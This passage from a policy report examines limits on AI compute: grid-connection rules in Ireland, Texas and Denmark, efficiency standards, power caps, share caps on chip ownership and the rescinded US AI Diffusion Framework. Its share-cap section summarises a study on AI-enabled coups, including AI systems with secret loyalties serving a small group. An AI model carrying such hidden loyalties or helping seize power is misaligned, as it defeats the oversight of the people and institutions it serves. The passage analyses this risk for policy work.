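- Below 1 MVA, the policy does not apply.

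The CRU counts only the part of a plant's capacity that the system can rely on. If that were 90%, a 100 MVA data centre would need a plant of about 111 MVA. The data centre may not draw its full allowance until the plant is running, and the network companies will reduce the allowance if the plant later proves unreliable. Data centres of 1 MVA or more must also match at least 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable electricity generated in the country. They have six years after switching on to reach that level, and generation that has had state support does not count.

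The policy sets no limit on data centres' total electricity use. A developer that pays for enough generation can connect as large a data centre as the local network has room for. The network companies' early market research suggests potential for another 5.8 GW of data centre demand in the medium term. That is more than six times the sector's average draw in 2025, although developers will probably build only some of it.

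### Texas and Denmark

Texas has a much longer queue. By August 2026, there were more than 1,800 requests to connect to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which serves most of the state. About 90% were for data centres. The requests totalled 474 GW, while the grid's record demand was a little over 90 GW, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. But Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's Public Utility Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

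Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in 2025, makes speculative requests for grid connections more expensive. According to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026), applicants must prove that they control a site, disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state, and pay for most of the grid upgrades they need. They must also agree that their power can be cut off during an emergency.

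The emergency duty would have little effect on AI development. A site that lost 100 hours a year would lose about 1% of its potential computing. Developers save the state of a training run at intervals, so they can resume it after an interruption. A site with its own generators might not have to stop at all. Ireland can similarly order customers on its high-voltage lines to cut their electricity use, but data centres that meet the new generation requirement are exempt.

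On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the commission and ERCOT to audit every data centre seeking a connection and to connect no more until they had finished. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) lists the information he wanted, including each project's finances, ownership, and expected use of power and water. ERCOT stopped its first group study of large users, known as Batch Zero. It also stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more the approval they need to switch on. On September 21, Abbott extended the pause to permits from the state's environmental agency.

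Permits resumed on November 16, before the audit was complete. As of November 28, National Law Review had found no public sign that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT's reports are due on December 10, and the commission plans to discuss them a week later. The pause could then continue for political reasons. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November and takes office in January, has promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers pass stricter rules.

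The Texas pause has at least helped to gather information. Before it began, the commission asked 377 data centre companies about their power and water use, and only 28 replied, Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. In the audit, which could lead a project to lose its connection, ERCOT got replies from 93% of 465 projects, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. A regulator that wanted to know who owned large AI sites could use the same leverage.

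Sorting the queue removes a lot of demand that was unlikely to appear, but much less of the real growth. In September ERCOT excluded projects totalling 302 GW from Batch Zero and conditionally placed 204 projects, totalling 66 GW, in its top tier. Those 204 alone would add more than 70% to the grid's record peak if they were all built and drew full power.

A Danish law of 2026 places data centres last in the queue for grid connections. This ranking works like a refusal while the grid is full, because homes, factories and heat pumps take whatever capacity becomes available. Once the grid has spare capacity, data centres can have all of it. The effect on AI therefore depends on how quickly the grid grows and how much electricity everyone else wants, and a government that ranks applicants has only limited control over either.

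### Why an efficiency standard is not a cap

Efficiency standards for data centres usually set a maximum power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the facility's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 requires data centres that open from July 2026 to reach a PUE of 1.2 within two years. Older ones must reach 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030.

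Suppose a site has 20 MW of computers and a PUE of 1.5, so it draws 30 MW. The owner doubles the computers to 40 MW and installs better cooling, which brings the PUE down to 1.2. The site now meets the strictest German limit but draws 48 MW, 60% more than before.

If the grid connection is fixed, a lower PUE leaves more power for computing. A 50 MW connection can supply about 33 MW to computers at a PUE of 1.5 and 42 MW at 1.2, a quarter more. PUE also does not measure what the computers do with their energy, so a hall full of idle servers can have a low PUE.

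Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Plateau That Never Comes*, examined the sustainability reporting of Google, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Meta and Equinix. All five promote efficiency and cleaner power while continuing to expand, and none accepts a limit on total demand. Google, for instance, reports a low PUE alongside yearly growth in its data centres' electricity use. Large data centres already have a PUE of about 1.1 to 1.2, according to the paper, so little saving remains. Going from 1.1 to a perfect 1.0 would cut a site's electricity use by only 9%.

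Gujral and colleagues criticise data centre growth and want those who propose to expand to prove that total burdens will fall, but they accept that the efficiency gains are real. Before the boom in generative AI, several influential studies argued that such gains could keep the sector's electricity use roughly flat while its workloads grew. An efficiency standard can therefore hold down total use when computing grows slowly, but it cannot do so at the present rate of growth in AI computing.

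The European Union is planning standards of its own. In September 2026 the European Commission published a scheme that rates data centres from A, for a PUE of 1.15 or less, to G, for a PUE above 1.9, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). The ratings impose no limit, but the Commission is consulting until December 14 on minimum performance standards that would. The thresholds under discussion are a PUE below 1.5 for existing data centres by 2030 and, for new ones, below 1.3 by design and below 1.4 within three years of opening, according to IO+'s *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (2026). These are looser than the 1.2 that Germany and the Netherlands require of new sites.

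IO+ expects the standards to become binding in the second quarter of 2027. That is probably too early, because the Commission plans only to propose legislation that quarter (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards*). The standards would also cover water use, waste heat and services to the grid (Mondaq, *Data Centres: New Regulation On Rating Scheme*).

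Mondaq's *Too Big To Ignore* reports that the EU aims to triple its data centre capacity in five to seven years. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's executive vice-president for the green transition, has said that tripling capacity "cannot mean tripling the pressure on our grids". The standards could keep the increase in electricity use slightly below threefold. If the computers' power tripled while the average PUE fell from 1.5 to 1.3, total use would rise 2.6-fold. Even a perfect PUE of 1.0 would leave it twice as high. IO+ cites a projection that EU data centres' electricity use will rise by two-thirds, from 68 TWh in 2024 to 114 TWh in 2030, which assumes either slower building than the target or much lighter use of what companies build.

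The Balanced Economy Project, a campaign group that opposes concentrated corporate power, argues in *Ireland is the cautionary tale for Europe's Cloud and AI Development Act* that the plan to triple Europe's data centre capacity would repeat Ireland's experience across the continent. It also points out that the Commission cannot give an exact figure for current capacity. Without one, it is hard to know when capacity has tripled, and a Europe-wide cap would be just as hard to set.

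### What a fixed number of megawatts buys

A fixed total would avoid these problems because it would cover the computers as well as the cooling. Its weakness is that chips keep getting more efficient. The table below applies the 34% annual gain that Pilz and colleagues found to a site limited to 50 MW. The site starts with Nvidia's GB200 chips at 2.9 kW each, including cooling, and runs them at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision.

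| Years after the limit begins | H100-equivalents, all chips replaced | FLOP in 90 days, all chips replaced | H100-equivalents, a fifth of chips replaced yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 43,000 |
| 1 | 58,000 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 46,000 |
| 3 | 104,000 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 65,000 |
| 5 | 186,000 | 5.8 × 10^26 | 113,000 |

If all its chips are the newest available, the site can do 4.3 times as much computing after five years on the same power. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 67 days at the start and about 16 days five years later. An operator that replaces only a fifth of its hardware each year still ends up with 2.6 times the original computing capacity.

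The rate is a past average for leading machines and could change. Over five years, improvement of 20% a year would multiply the site's computing power by 2.5, and 40% a year would multiply it by 5.4. Switching to less precise arithmetic could raise these figures further, and better algorithms would let developers achieve more with each FLOP.

To keep computing speed constant under the 34% rate, a government would have to lower the 50 MW limit to 37 MW after one year, 21 MW after three and 12 MW after five. It could write this schedule into law in advance, but if chips improved more slowly than expected, the permitted computing speed would fall unintentionally. Owners would also have to leave most of their buildings and power equipment unused, which they would resist. A limit in H100-equivalents would need no schedule, but inspectors would have to examine chips as well as electricity meters.

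The unit of the limit also matters, because a limit in megawatts controls the speed of computing and a limit in megawatt-hours controls the total amount. A site that draws 50 MW all year uses 438,000 MWh. Under an annual limit of 438,000 MWh, an operator could instead build a 200 MW site, run it at full power for three months and then switch it off. Either site could perform about 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP over the year, but the larger one would finish in a quarter of the time. Few companies would want to leave expensive chips idle for nine months, but one racing a competitor might.

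### On-site generation

A data centre can generate its own electricity, which is the largest gap in any limit that relies on grid connections. Jacobs reports that projects with their own power are exempt from the Texas pause on connections because they do not need the grid. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) says more cautiously that they "may not be subject" to the directive. Kern judges that the projects actually going ahead in Texas have their own power and a customer. One of his examples is a plant that Chevron is building to supply Microsoft without the grid.

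The pause on environmental permits could have closed much of this gap, because a gas-fired plant needs an air permit. But within days of Abbott's September letter, the agency sent out preliminary approvals for three gas projects meant to supply data centres, according to a report Kern cites by the campaign groups FracTracker and Public Citizen. The governor's press secretary denied that the agency had approved any permits. After the agency resumed normal reviews, the first data centre permit appears to have been an air pollution permit for SpaceX's $24 billion project at Starbase.

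Long queues for grid connections have the same effect as a pause. In Britain the queue grew by 460% in the six months to June 2025, and some projects face waits of up to 15 years. Mondaq's *Too Big To Ignore* cites reports that data centres there now plan to use the gas network for their main electricity supply, as some already do in the United States. If so, limits on grid connections could raise emissions without reducing computing.

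Ireland's government opposes "islanded" data centres, which run mainly on their own fossil-fuel generation and have no grid connection. But the energy regulator, the CRU, has concluded that existing law does not give it a sufficient basis to act on their gas connections, according to Mondaq's *Data centres key points in consultation on electricity connection policy*. The CRU can therefore do little about data centres that stay off the grid, although it can require those applying for a grid connection to have their own generators.

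Generating power on site costs money and takes time, so a limit on grid connections still slows building somewhat. It has the least effect on the richest companies, which also train the largest AI models. A limit meant to restrain AI would have to apply to all the power a facility uses, whatever its source. New York's moratorium comes close, because its 50 MW threshold is based on the power a data centre could use, not the size of its grid connection. Governments can also restrict the fuel supply, as New Mexico's regulators did when they blocked a gas pipeline for Oracle, but this would not stop a site that ran on solar panels and batteries.

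### A fixed quantity or a price

A government could tax data centres' electricity use instead of limiting it. The standard analysis of this choice, Martin Weitzman's "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974), considers a regulator that does not know exactly what compliance will cost companies. Under a tax, companies cut back until a further cut would cost more than paying the tax, so the regulator knows the cost of the last cut in advance but not the total reduction. A limit fixes the total reduction but leaves its cost uncertain.

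Weitzman showed which mistake is worse on average. For smooth cost and benefit curves, the expected advantage of a price over a quantity is:

*Δ = σ² (B″ + C″) ÷ 2(C″)²*

σ² measures the uncertainty about the cost of each further cut. C″ is the rate at which that cost rises as companies cut more, and B″ is the rate at which the benefit of each further cut changes. B″ is normally negative, because the first cuts do the most good. If the cost of each further cut rises steeply and the benefit stays nearly constant, Δ is positive and a price is better. If the benefit changes faster than the cost, as it does near a danger point, Δ is negative and a quantity limit is better. Greater uncertainty makes the choice matter more but does not change which option is better.

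Whether a quantity limit or a price works better depends on which harm the government wants to prevent. Exceeding a substation's maximum load can cause a blackout, so a quantity limit makes sense for the local grid during hours of high demand. One more tonne of carbon dioxide does about as much damage as the tonne before it, which favours a price. Nobody knows how the risks of advanced AI rise with computing. If systems become dangerous above some level of computing, a quantity limit is the better choice, provided the government can tell roughly where that level is. The case for a price is stronger if the risk rises gradually.

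A tax on electricity would have to be very high to affect AI companies much. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw 1.4 kW, or about 12 MWh a year, which costs about $600 at $50 per MWh. If the chip and its share of the server cost $40,000 and last five years, the hardware costs $8,000 a year. A tax of $100 per MWh would triple the price of electricity but add only about 14% to the combined yearly cost of hardware and electricity. A company that expected its next model to be worth billions would pay it. The tax would also weaken over time, as a limit in megawatts would, because each new generation of chips needs less electricity for the same work.

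Under a system of tradable allowances, a government would decide how many megawatt-hours data centres could use in a year, issue that many allowances, and let companies buy and sell them. Trading lets the companies that value electricity most have it without raising the total. The EU has run a market of this kind for carbon dioxide since 2005. Marc Roberts and Michael Spence showed in 1976 that a mixture of permits and charges can do better than either alone. In practice, this often means the government sells extra allowances once the price reaches a ceiling. That protects companies from extreme costs, but the total can then rise just when demand for computing is strongest.

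Trading allowances suits a government that cares only about total electricity use. It is less suited to AI safety, because the highest bidders may well be the companies training the most capable models. A university or a hospital's data centre could sell its allowances to them, and frontier training would grow while total electricity use stayed within the limit.

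## Limits on the share of compute one entity may hold

If companies could trade electricity allowances freely, the largest AI developers might end up with most of them. A share cap would prevent that by limiting how much of the total one company or state may hold. A similar cap could apply to chips. CASSE's proposed Limits to AI Act includes a limit on concentration, but no country appears to have enacted a share cap on compute.

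### Why limit shares

One reason for a limit is market power. A company that owns much of the world's AI hardware can charge more to rent it out, or keep it for its own models and leave rivals without enough. Google, for instance, rents chips to Anthropic while competing with it through its laboratory, Google DeepMind. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause is heavy buying by OpenAI and Anthropic, so the rise is not evidence of abuse by the owners.

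The other reason is political. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state. Even dictators now need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems better than the top human experts at weapons development, strategy and cyber offence could make their cooperation unnecessary. According to the paper, the people most likely to attempt a coup are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

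Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors: AI systems loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to capabilities that would help in a coup. A share cap is at best a partial safeguard against a coup because it bears mainly on exclusive access, and only on part of it. They distinguish concentration between AI projects from concentration within a leading project. A cap could leave ten companies with similar hardware, but each would still have a chief executive who might misuse it. One of the ten could also gain exclusive capabilities through better algorithms.

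### Who owns the chips

Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of Google's compute comes from its own chip, the TPU. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, with each share calculated from a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

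| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12–13% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| All Chinese companies together | just over 1 million | 5% |
| Everyone else | about 5 million | about 24% |

Four companies would exceed a 10% cap. The five American companies at the top of the table, called hyperscalers for the size of their data-centre fleets, raised their combined share of compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's newsletter reports a rise from about 60% to about two-thirds using the same dataset, so a difference of a few points means little.

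The estimates are based on company accounts, analysts' reports and data on individual sites. For Google's TPUs alone, the confidence interval runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. If everything else in the table is right, Google's share is between about 22% and 27%, well over 10%. Meta's share is too close to 10% for estimates of this quality to show whether it had broken the law.

The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Adding Epoch AI's later median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would raise the share to about 8%.

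### Owned, operated or rented

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company that provides them. By that count, OpenAI and Anthropic own almost no chips, although they are two of the world's largest users of compute. A 10% cap on ownership would not stop OpenAI from renting all the chips owned by ten different companies.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference, whoever owns it. The shares below depend on the estimate of total compute. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI puts the number in operation at about 16 million if the delay is three months and 12 million if it is six.

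| Developer | Use in December 2025 (90% interval), millions of H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million sold | Share of 16 million operating | Share of 12 million operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 9% | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 8% | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 5% | 6% | 8% |
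| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 3% | 4% | 5% |

OpenAI would exceed a 10% cap on compute use if the total counted only working chips, but not if it counted every chip sold. Google owns 25% of compute, but its AI laboratory uses 10% or less by two of the three totals, because Google also rents chips to customers and uses them to run search and advertising.

A cap based on use would still have to define "use". Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud for its own customers, and OpenAI receives some of the revenue but does not control the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that counting this work would add about 25% to OpenAI's compute, which would raise its share of operating chips from 11% to nearly 14%.

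One company may own a chip, another may decide who gets time on it, and a third may run its model there. Microsoft, for example, obtains some of its capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers. A rental deal can also quickly move a large amount of compute to a new user, and a count based on ownership would not show the change. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

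Which chips should count toward an entity's share depends on the purpose of the cap. An owner or operator can cut off a rival's access to compute, so a cap meant to protect competition should count the chips that companies own or operate. A cap meant to keep one developer from getting far ahead should count the chips that developers use. A law could set both limits, but it should not count owned and rented chips toward a single limit, because every rented chip would then count twice, once for its owner and once for its renter.

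A cap on use would soon matter more. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of operating compute at the end of 2025, and both have been growing faster than the industry. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies start with a combined share of 20% and grow a third faster than the world each year. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five.

### Share of what?

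A law could measure shares against world, allied or national compute. Suppose a company has 2 million H100-equivalents, all in the United States. It holds 10% of the world's 20 million, or about 10.5% if the total leaves out Chinese companies. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so the company holds about 14% of the compute there.

A national total is the easiest to measure and enforce, but a company could reduce its share by moving chips abroad. A world total avoids this, but it would require the regulator to estimate hardware in countries that do not report it, especially China, and every error would change the limit for companies at home.

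A company can't work out its share of compute without knowing how much everyone else has, so the regulator would have to publish a total at intervals and convert the percentage limit into a fixed number of H100-equivalents until the next count. Stanford HAI reports that world compute is growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a 10% limit based on a year-old total would allow only 3% of the current one. With quarterly counts, the limit would fall to a little over 7% of the true total by the end of each quarter.

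The law would also have to specify which uses of compute count. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that about half of Meta's AI chips select posts and advertisements for its users. Excluding those chips would reduce Meta's share from 11% to around 6%. But an exclusion would encourage companies to relabel their hardware, and chips used to rank advertisements could later be used to train a model.

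### Affiliates, joint ventures and governments

A company can easily divide its chips among subsidiaries to avoid a cap, so the usual answer is to add up everything under the same ultimate parent. Joint ventures are harder to count. If two companies each own half of a venture with 1 million H100-equivalents, the law could credit each with 500,000, in proportion to its stake, or with the full million, because either might be able to direct the hardware. Proportional counting makes the shares add up to 100%, but the stricter rule makes it harder to hide control behind a minority stake.

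Financing also makes it harder to decide which company holds a data centre's compute. Epoch AI attributes some data centres to a technology company even though outside investors own part of them through a special-purpose company, as they will with Meta's planned Hyperion site. If a law counted only the chips a company legally owned, Google could comply by selling its chips to an investment fund and leasing them back the same day, and it would still have the use of all of them.

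Stakes in AI developers raise the same problem on a larger scale. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025. If a rule had counted all of a company's compute toward the total of any shareholder owning at least 20% of the company, Microsoft's total would have included the chips OpenAI rented from other companies.

The other likely gap is an exemption for governments. A government that exempted itself could become the largest holder of compute, and Davidson and colleagues consider heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to stage a coup. Counting the state's own chips and those of companies it controls would formally close the gap, but a government could still commandeer private data centres in an emergency, and officials would be reluctant to penalise their own defence ministry for exceeding the cap.

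### The arithmetic of a 10% cap

Take a firm with 25% of the world's compute, as Google has, and a new cap of 10%. If *s* is its share and *c* is the cap, it can comply by selling or by shutting chips down:

*fraction of its chips to sell = (s − c) ÷ s*

*fraction of its chips to shut down = (s − c) ÷ (s × (1 − c))*

To cut its share of world compute from 25% to 10%, the firm can sell chips or shut them down. Selling leaves the world total unchanged, so the firm must sell 60% of its stock. Shutting chips down also shrinks the total, so the firm must shut down about 67%. If it holds 5 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, it must sell 3 million or shut down about 3.3 million. Shutting them down would leave it with 1.67 million out of 16.7 million.

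The firm could also stop buying and keep its 5 million. Its share would fall to 10% once the rest of the world had grown from 15 million to 45 million, which would take about 11 months at 3.3-fold annual growth. Under a law with a one-year grace period, Google might therefore comply by forgoing a year of purchases, without giving up any existing hardware.

These figures apply only if Google is the sole firm over the limit, but Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would exceed it too. The four would have about 5.2 million H100-equivalents to sell. All other holders together have less than 7 million, so they would need to increase their hardware by about three-quarters to buy the excess. If the four shut down their excess instead, each shutdown would lower the world total and tighten the limit for the other three. Each would end with about 1.1 million out of a world total of 11 million, a loss of 78%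 for Google and 44% for the world.

Most of Google's chips would also be awkward to sell. Even if Google sold all its non-TPU chips, a little over a million H100-equivalents, it would still have to dispose of nearly 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, and buyers would need its software and technical support to use them well. A market for TPUs is starting to form. Epoch AI (2026) notes that Broadcom, Google's partner in making them, plans to sell them to outside customers such as Anthropic.

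A 10% cap requires at least ten holders, but it doesn't limit the total amount of compute. Ten equal holders would each have 2 million H100-equivalents today and, at the present rate of growth, 6.6 million a year later, without exceeding the cap. Two million is already a large amount, enough for about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days at 8-bit precision.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The nearest precedent in AI policy is the US Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. It limited where companies put their chips, not how many they had, and it had a different purpose. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the aims as keeping the technology from moving offshore and having the world's AI run "on American rails".

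The rule reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) set percentage limits for companies that wanted a general authorisation to build data centres abroad. Only companies based in the United States or one of 18 listed partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could apply.

- No more than 25% of a company's AI computing power could be outside those 19 places.
- No more than 7% could be in any one country outside them.
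- A company with its headquarters in the United States had to keep at least half of its computing power there.

The limits were percentages of each company's own total compute, which made them simple to check. An American company with 5 million H100-equivalents could have placed up to 1.25 million outside the listed countries, with no more than 350,000 in any one unlisted country. If the company doubled its total, both limits would have doubled too. The rule set no limit on the share of the world's AI chips that one company could own.

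The definitions would still be useful to anyone drafting a share cap. A company's holding included chips owned by any parent or subsidiary, and any separate company operating the chips would have needed its own authorisation. Companies would have reported their chips twice a year for each facility, including those lost, damaged or resold.

Most other countries received a fixed allocation of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the allocation was worth about 50,000 H100s. Governments could double their allocation by giving the United States security assurances. Because the limit was set in units of performance, newer chips would not have let a country hold more computing power under it, as they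 do under a limit set in megawatts.

The country allocation was much less restrictive than it looked, because chips that went to specially approved companies did not count towards it. Each of these companies could install up to 5.06 billion TPP in a country by 2027, or about 320,000 H100s. A country with three of them could have had 960,000 H100s on top of its allocation of 50,000. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year, needed no licence.

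The government dropped the Framework, so how it would have worked is unknown. Oracle and Nvidia objected that it would push foreign buyers towards Chinese suppliers, and seven Republican senators warned of "unregulated cheap substitutes", according to Finance News Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs*. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Framework and told officials not to enforce it. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), from BIS, the department's export-control bureau, criticised the Framework for burdening companies and damaging relations with dozens of countries it had put in a second tier.

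A replacement took eighteen months. A draft from early 2026 would have required foreign buyers with 200,000 or more of Nvidia's GB300 chips in one country to invest in American AI infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that the Commerce Department withdrew the draft.

The rule that finally rescinded the Framework took effect on November 19, 2026. It does not limit how a company distributes its chips, but it does count rented compute. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to supply a data centre that gives companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries remote access to more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s). The rule adds up capacity across data centres that work as a single pool, and exempts computing used only for commercial recommender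 systems. It can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes later, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The United States has therefore shown that a regulation can define compute by who uses it and who ultimately controls the user. It is less clear whether the law permits this. The bureau had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because nothing was shipped to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the bureau had also lobbied for a bill to give it authority over remote access. A share cap on rented compute inside the United States would almost certainly need an act of Congress, since export law does not cover domestic rentals.

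### Caps on spectrum and bank deposits

Governments have more experience with share caps in other industries. In 1994 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio frequencies in the United States, barred any company from holding more than 45 MHz of the roughly 180 MHz then available for mobile telephone service in one area. That was a quarter of the total, so each area had room for at least four competitors. To stop companies from evading the cap through partial ownership, the FCC generally treated a stake of 20% or more as full ownership.

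The cap lasted less than a decade. The FCC raised it to 55 MHz in rural areas in 1999 and everywhere else in 2001, then abolished it from January 2003. Since then the FCC has judged deals one at a time and looked more closely when a company would hold more than about a third of the suitable spectrum. The number of national mobile operators fell from six in 2001 to four by the end of 2005, and to three in 2020. Ending the cap made consolidation easier, although each merger also had to pass a competition review. Setting the cap in megahertz was also a drafting weakness, because the limit would have become stricter as the government released more frequencies, which it did from 2006.

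The cap on bank deposits is still in force. Under the Riegle-Neal Act of 1994, federal regulators generally may not approve an interstate bank acquisition that would give the buyer more than 10% of all insured deposits in the United States. A bank may grow past 10% by attracting customers or by buying a failing bank. In 2010 Congress extended the limit to acquisitions of savings institutions and added a similar limit based on financial companies' liabilities.

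JPMorgan Chase already held more than 10% of deposits when it bought First Republic in May 2023, under an exception for failing banks. The cap has probably prevented some large mergers, but it has not kept every bank below 10%.

The deposit cap is a less promising model for AI than the spectrum cap. Google and Microsoft reached their present shares by buying or designing new chips, not by taking over other owners of chips, so a limit on acquisitions would not have affected them. The spectrum cap applied to holdings however a company acquired them, but the FCC issued every licence itself and knew who held each one. No regulator has a comparable register of AI chips (see the section on verification and enforcement).

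### Antitrust alternatives

Competition law can already address concentrated compute without a numerical cap. In the United States, merger review under section 7 of the Clayton Act lets the authorities challenge an acquisition that may substantially lessen competition. Like the deposit cap, merger review does not cover growth without a merger, and ordering a million chips from Nvidia is not normally a merger.

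Ownership of AI compute is also not especially concentrated by the measure that competition authorities use, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the market shares. With the estimates above, the five hyperscalers contribute about 1,240 points, and everyone else adds perhaps a few dozen. Ten equal holders would score 1,000, and the 2023 US Merger Guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. A court would probably look at a narrower market, such as renting large clusters for training, where the figure could be much higher. But on ownership alone, a competition authority would have trouble showing that Google's 25% was a problem, and a legislature worried about coups would have to justify a cap on other grounds.

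Separation would forbid a company that rents out computing from also developing frontier models. Separating Google's cloud from Google DeepMind, for example, would remove the incentive to favour an in-house laboratory. The US government similarly split AT&T's long-distance business from its local telephone companies in 1984 because AT&T could use its control of local lines against long-distance rivals. But separation would not reduce anyone's share of the chips, and DeepMind could rent back all the computing it had used before.

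An access duty would require large owners to rent compute to competitors on fair terms. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 imposed a similar duty on local telephone companies, and years of litigation followed over which parts of their networks they had to share and at what price. Sharing AI chips would be harder, because if every chip is busy, the regulator has to decide whose work stops. An access duty would also spread compute to more developers, which would help competition but would not slow AI development.

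These tools suit the economic argument for a share cap better than the political one. They address harm to customers and competitors, after an investigation that can take years. A cap sets a limit in advance, even for a company that has done nothing wrong. This helps if the danger is a sudden seizure of power, but does harm if it breaks up an efficient company for no benefit.

### Objections, and who gains

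One objection to a cap is that regulators may find a few large holders easier to oversee than many smaller ones. Five companies, all with headquarters in the same country, now hold 71% of the world's AI compute. Forced sales could spread the same chips among dozens of owners with smaller compliance departments, and hardware could go missing with each resale. Supporters of a cap can reply that ten or twenty owners would still be manageable, since most financial regulators supervise far more banks than that, and that very large companies are better able to resist or influence a regulator. Both replies are reasonable for a cap of 10%, but the objection would be much stronger for a cap of 1%, which would require at least a hundred holders.

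Dispersal might also make developers race harder. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses how much safety to adopt. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and disaster is more likely the less safety the winner chose. In the model, adding teams can raise the risk because each team has a smaller lead and so less room for caution. The effect is strongest when taking risks matters more to winning than skill does.

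The model is less relevant to a cap on ownership than to a cap on use. Spreading Google's and Microsoft's chips among more owners would not create new developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic could rent from the new owners as they do from the current ones. A cap on use could bring more companies up to the frontier or hold the leaders back to the level of those behind them, and either would shrink the leads that are protective in the model. But a lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to improve safety, and a company far ahead of everyone else would also be best placed to seize power in the way that Davidson and colleagues describe. There is reason to prefer a few developers with comfortable leads if accidents are the greater worry, and many developers if coups are.

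The interaction between a share cap and a freeze on building matters more in practice, because moratoria already exist. A freeze by itself locks in existing shares. Google would keep its quarter of the world's compute, and a new company could get chips only by renting or buying them from current owners, who could charge more as demand grew. The limits on construction and electricity covered so far would tend to help incumbents in the same way.

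Adding a share cap would solve that problem but would be very disruptive. While the total grows more than threefold a year, a company over the limit can comply by waiting for others to catch up. Under a worldwide freeze the others cannot grow, so Google would have to sell 60% of its chips or shut down even more. A gentler option is to let some building continue and reserve the new capacity for smaller holders. In its 2016–17 auction of television frequencies, the FCC similarly reserved part of the spectrum for companies with few low-frequency licences. Singapore's competition for data-centre capacity could work the same way if the government scored applicants on how little they already had. The largest companies' shares would then fall gradually, without forced sales, but only as fast as the government allowed total compute to rise.

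## Limits on the size of training runs and clusters

A developer could obey every limit described so far and still train a larger model by running its chips for longer or devoting more of them to one run. A ceiling on training compute would prevent this by limiting the number of FLOP any single run may use. No government appears to have enacted such a ceiling, and existing laws set only thresholds.

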